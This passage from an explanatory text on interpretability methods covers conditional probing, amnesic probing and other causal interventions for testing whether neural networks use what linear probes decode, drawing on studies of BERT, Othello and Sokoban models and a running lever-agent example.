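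Their solution is to give the baseline's information to both probes. If B is the baseline and h is the hidden activity, they train one probe on B and h together and another on B with zeros in place of h:

conditional performance = performance(B, h) − performance(B, 0)

The score then measures only what the hidden activity adds to B, and the hidden activity isn't penalized for lacking information that B already provides. Pimentel's gain has a similar purpose, but in practice it is the difference between the scores of two separate probes.

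Conditional probing rests on a definition of information from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with a predictive family V, the set of models an observer may use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Z, given X, is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Z | X) = minimum over f in V of the expected value of −log₂ f(Z given X)

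(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since no single member may reach it.) H_V(Z) is the same quantity when the observer sees no input, and the usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

The family V must include models that ignore X, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero. This requirement guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does for a reader who can't break the code.

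Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to measure what h adds to B:

I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h)

They used this to compare how much information ELMo's first and second layers have about parts of speech. Subtracting the word embeddings' score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the first layer's lead. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information already available from the word embeddings faded, while the information added by context lasted much deeper into the network.

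For the lever agent, B could be the pulls and payoffs from the last ten steps. The expected losses of three linear probes might be:

| Input to the probe | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Last ten pulls and payoffs | 0.82 |
| Hidden activity | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.66 |

Subtracting the separate losses gives the hidden activity a 0.12-bit advantage. Its conditional usable information is 0.82 − 0.66 = 0.16 bits, so the probe on hidden activity isn't just decoding a weighted sum of recent pulls and payoffs. The extra information might come from steps more than ten back, or from the network combining each payoff with the pull that produced it, which a linear probe on the raw history can't do. An untrained network also combines them to some extent, so the researcher should calculate the same figure for the untrained copies.

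The answer also depends on how the researcher constructs the baseline. Suppose they gave the probe the complete history, with a plus sign on each payoff from the right lever and a minus sign on each payoff from the left. If both levers' payoffs are normally distributed with the same spread, the best possible estimate of the better lever depends only on a weighted sum of these signed payoffs and the pulls. With enough training data, a linear probe on this baseline would match an ideal observer. Adding hidden activity then couldn't improve the probe's accuracy, even if the agent had worked out the better lever perfectly. The baseline should therefore include the variables that might explain the probe's score without the computation the researcher is looking for, but not the result of that computation.

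## Does the network use what the probe decodes?

A network can carry a variable in its hidden activity without its behaviour depending on that variable. Two 2020 studies demonstrated this with language networks. One study made a variable useless during training and could still decode it. The other removed variables from a trained network and measured whether its performance suffered.

### Decodable but useless

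Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on the 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so telling past from present could not help with the task. They trained others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences, using different verbs for training and testing.

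In one type of network, the probes were 82.9 per cent accurate after mixed-tense training and 82.8 per cent after past-tense training; chance was 50 per cent. Probes for whether the subject and object were singular or plural gave similar results. The probes had 200 hidden units, so they weren't linear, but this can't explain why they were about equally accurate after both kinds of training.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which reflected earlier training on large amounts of text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.8 and 63.1 per cent, still above chance and still almost the same for both kinds of training.

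In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes detected it well above chance. The probes did worse on smaller networks, perhaps because those networks have less room for irrelevant information.

### Removing a property from BERT

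Those experiments show that a network can carry a variable it never had a reason to use. To find out what an existing network uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works like this:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
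2. Remove every direction the probe uses, by projecting the hidden vectors onto the remaining dimensions.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until a new probe does barely better than always choosing the most common label.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
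|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode where phrases start and end, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt predictions, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

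The phrase result is limited to an experiment in which the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. The effect was largest when they removed phrase-boundary information from the middle layers. BERT may therefore use this information in those layers and pass it through later layers without using it.

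### An intervention on the lever agent

The lever researcher could test for use, one of Harding's criteria for representation, by changing the hidden activity along the probe's direction while the agent plays. To give the probe a chosen score s, they replace each hidden vector h with

h′ = h + (s − w · h − b) w / ‖w‖²

The probe's score for h′ is exactly s, and nothing changes in any direction perpendicular to w. If the researcher standardised the activity, w should be the weights converted back to the original units. The test has five steps:

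1. To erase the decoded information, set s to its average over all episodes, so that the score no longer varies.
2. To reverse the information, set s in right-is-better episodes to its average in left-is-better ones, and vice versa.
3. Make the change at every step. Otherwise the agent could work out the better lever again from later payoffs.
4. Repeat the test with random directions. For a reversal, move the activity the same distance. For an erasure, choose directions along which the activity varies about as much as it does along w, because erasing a direction with hardly any variation does nothing.
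5. Compare the agent's choices with what the variable predicts.

The agent normally pulls the better lever 63 per cent of the time. If its choices depend on the decoded information, reversing that information should make it pull the better lever only about 37 per cent of the time. Random shifts should leave the figure near 63. Erasing the information is a weaker test, because it should lower the figure to 50 per cent, as would any change that simply disrupts the agent's play.

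### Redundant copies

Erasing one direction may not erase the variable. *Refit the Probe* gives an example with two hidden units that both hold the same variable, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first unit, erasing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can decode y from the second unit. The network's accuracy drops sharply if its later computation depends on the first unit and stays the same if it depends on the second. Neither result shows whether the network could perform its task without y.

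Yuhang Jiang tested this on 60 small networks of five types. The networks tracked whether the number of ones so far was odd, how a series of permutations combined, or how deeply brackets were nested. After erasing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activity. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

On the bracket task, erasing that one direction lowered the networks' accuracy by up to about a third, even though new probes could still decode the depth perfectly. On the other two tasks, it lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which a researcher might have taken as proof that the networks didn't use the variable.

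Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, and measured the damage as a share of the network's accuracy above chance:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, the average drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. Removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 0.04. This shows that the directions were essential as a group, even though each had looked unimportant on its own.

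However, some of these results fail the paper's own test. In LSTMs, a type of network, new probes on the odd-or-even task were still 86 per cent accurate after Jiang removed 100 directions, yet the relative drop was 0.97. The drop shows that those networks needed the removed directions, but not that they needed the variable, because the variable was still largely decodable. The evidence is cleaner for Mamba-2, another type of network, where removal reduced the accuracy of new probes to 52 per cent, with chance at 50, and the relative drop was also 0.97.

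One network gave the opposite result. Removing 23 directions lowered the probe's accuracy to 51 per cent without reducing the network's performance. The network presumably still had the information in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

Redundancy could also explain a result in image recognition. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that removing the units that linear probes identify as most important reduced accuracy only slightly, and only in some cases. If other units carry the same information, a network can often perform nearly as well without the units that the probe ranks highest.

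The layer where a variable is easiest to decode may also differ from the layer where disturbing it does the most harm. In a 12-layer language model that Jiang trained further on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but erasing the probe's direction did the most damage at the layer four before it.

### Damage to other properties

Removing many directions gets rid of spare copies of the variable but can also destroy unrelated information. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so when Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions to erase information about dependency labels, only 30 remained.

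Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with more precise tools. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average vector and the average of all the others. In this experiment, LEACE also removed one direction per label. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after removing the property, and then after removing the same number of random directions.

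| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions damaged BERT's predictions more than removing the property's own directions in two of the three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues rightly say that INLP therefore can't link those properties to BERT's predictions. The likely reason is that they removed so many directions, 779 for dependency labels and 765 for detailed parts of speech. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. The probes' directions probably overlapped more, so removing them left slightly more of the representation.

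Results from the newer methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing dependency labels with LEACE lowered accuracy by 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP in the same study. Most of the damage in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from removing other information.

### Probes that use correlated features

An intervention can also go wrong because the probe's direction mixes the target with something else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this mixing can happen even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution when the classes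 are separable.

Suppose one of the lever agent's units encodes the better lever. Its value is +3 for right and −3 for left on most steps, but only +1 or −1 on a few difficult ones. A second unit encodes the last pull as +1 or −1, and on the difficult steps the last pull happens to match the better lever. The first unit alone identifies the better lever every time, with a margin of 1. But weighting both units equally increases the margin to √2 (about 1.4), so the probe will use both.

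Now suppose that the agent makes no use of the first unit and simply repeats its last pull, as encoded by the second. If the units' values are x₁ and x₂, erasing the probe's direction changes the second to

x₂′ = (x₂ − x₁) / 2

When x₁ is +3, this value is negative whatever the last pull was, so the agent pulls left. When x₁ is −3, the agent pulls right. The erasure makes the agent choose the worse lever on most steps, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent had been using its knowledge of which lever was better.

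In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on text classifiers, INLP removed more of the features needed for the task as the correlation between the task and the property grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. They warn that researchers using amnesic probing can mistake this damage for evidence that the network uses the property. Training the probe on data where the two variables are unrelated reduces the risk, but this isn't possible when the variables coincide completely, as reasoning type and source benchmark did in the Qwen3-14B study.

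### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed evaluating interventions by their completeness, which is how fully they change the target variable, and their selectivity, which is how little they change other variables. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, to compare a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

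They tested interventions on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target variable was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The other variable was whether the noun just before the blank ("keys") is singular or plural, which shouldn't affect the verb. To score each intervention, they trained separate validation probes on data in which the two variables were independent.

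For an intervention that switches singular to plural, completeness is the probability p that the validation probe then gives to "plural". For one that removes the information, it is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is highest when the probe gives each answer 50 per cent. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

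| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the information | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the information | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activity to the other side of the probes' boundaries. In layers 1 to 9, non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep, but no method was reliable in every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that switching a value is a better test than removing it.

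That fits the lever example, but the low completeness of the removal methods may be partly an artefact. INLP's 0.33 means that the validation probe still assigned an average probability of about 83 per cent to one answer or the other, whether or not that answer was right. The validation probes were not trained on activity that was neither singular nor plural, so they may have been confidently wrong. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this problem and attribute it to the idea of removal itself, since no English sentence has a subject without a number.

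### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The Sokoban study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offers some of the better evidence that an agent uses what a probe decodes. The agent's recurrent layers have the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. For each square, a linear probe used only those 32 numbers to predict whether the agent would step there later in the episode and, if so, from which direction. Other probes made the same kind of prediction about the agent pushing boxes off a square.

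Most squares have the label "never", so overall accuracy would be misleading. The researchers used F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. Probes on the last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for the four directions of the agent's movement. Baseline probes that received the visible contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth. When probes received a 3 × 3 patch of squares, they scored about 0.87 from hidden activity and 0.34 from the visible board.

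This baseline is fairly easy to beat because it uses only a small patch of the board. But the agent's hidden activity also predicted its later moves better after it had stood still for five steps, even though the board hadn't changed. This is hard to explain unless the agent was still computing its route.

The researchers then tried to change that route. They used 400 specially built levels, each with a short and a long route. In 200 levels the agent had to walk the route, and in the other 200 it had to push a box along it. The agent normally chose the short route. At every step, the researchers added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the activity at each square of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so disrupting its play didn't count. As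 a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points in layer 3. Because there were only two routes, almost any disturbance on the short one may sometimes send the agent the other way. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

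In the examples shown, after the intervention steered the agent away from certain squares, the probes decoded a new route that included squares the intervention hadn't altered. Together with the behavioural results, this is good evidence that the agent uses the decoded directions to choose its route, although steering alone wouldn't prove that it plans.

### What a failed probe shows

Low linear probe accuracy can mislead too, because a network can use information that isn't linearly decodable. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, "the information cannot be used by the model", but this isn't true of linear probes in general.

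The standard example is the exclusive-or, a variable that depends on whether two others match. Suppose one of the lever agent's units encodes the latest pull as +1 for right and −1 for left, and another encodes the payoff as +1 for high and −1 for low. Whether that step is evidence for the right lever is given by

y = pull × payoff

If all four combinations are equally common, y is uncorrelated with either unit. A logistic regression on the two units does best with both weights at zero, so it performs at chance. No linear boundary classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly. But later layers could easily compute y from the two units, and so could a non-linear probe.

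In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent on the random network, so their accuracy depended on the network's training. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

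In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found the linear representation by relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours", which raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent. "Mine" means black when black is to move and white when white is, so a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is.

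The linear probes' 75 per cent accuracy can also be explained by empty squares. These made up about 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76 per cent. The linear probes had apparently learned almost nothing about colour as such.

Both teams also tested whether the network used the board. They altered its activity so that the probe decoded a disc of the opposite colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding the probe's directions for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. They did not compare this with adding random directions, but a random shift would be very unlikely to produce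 the right moves for a different board.

The network may not rely on the board alone to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it had sometimes computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could decode the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Altering the board in the network's activations still worked at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors.

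If the lever probe had scored at chance, the researcher should therefore run more checks before concluding that the agent doesn't track the better lever. They could test the procedure by probing the same vectors for the last pull, which should be easy to decode. They could try lighter penalties, more episodes and other ways of labelling the variable, such as whether the lever the agent has just pulled is the better one. They could also train a non-linear probe and compare it with the same probe on untrained copies. If the procedure works but none of these attempts finds the variable, the agent may still track the better lever in a form that the probes missed. But if the agent's choices also stay the same when the payoffs start to favour the other lever, such a representation would explain little about its behaviour.
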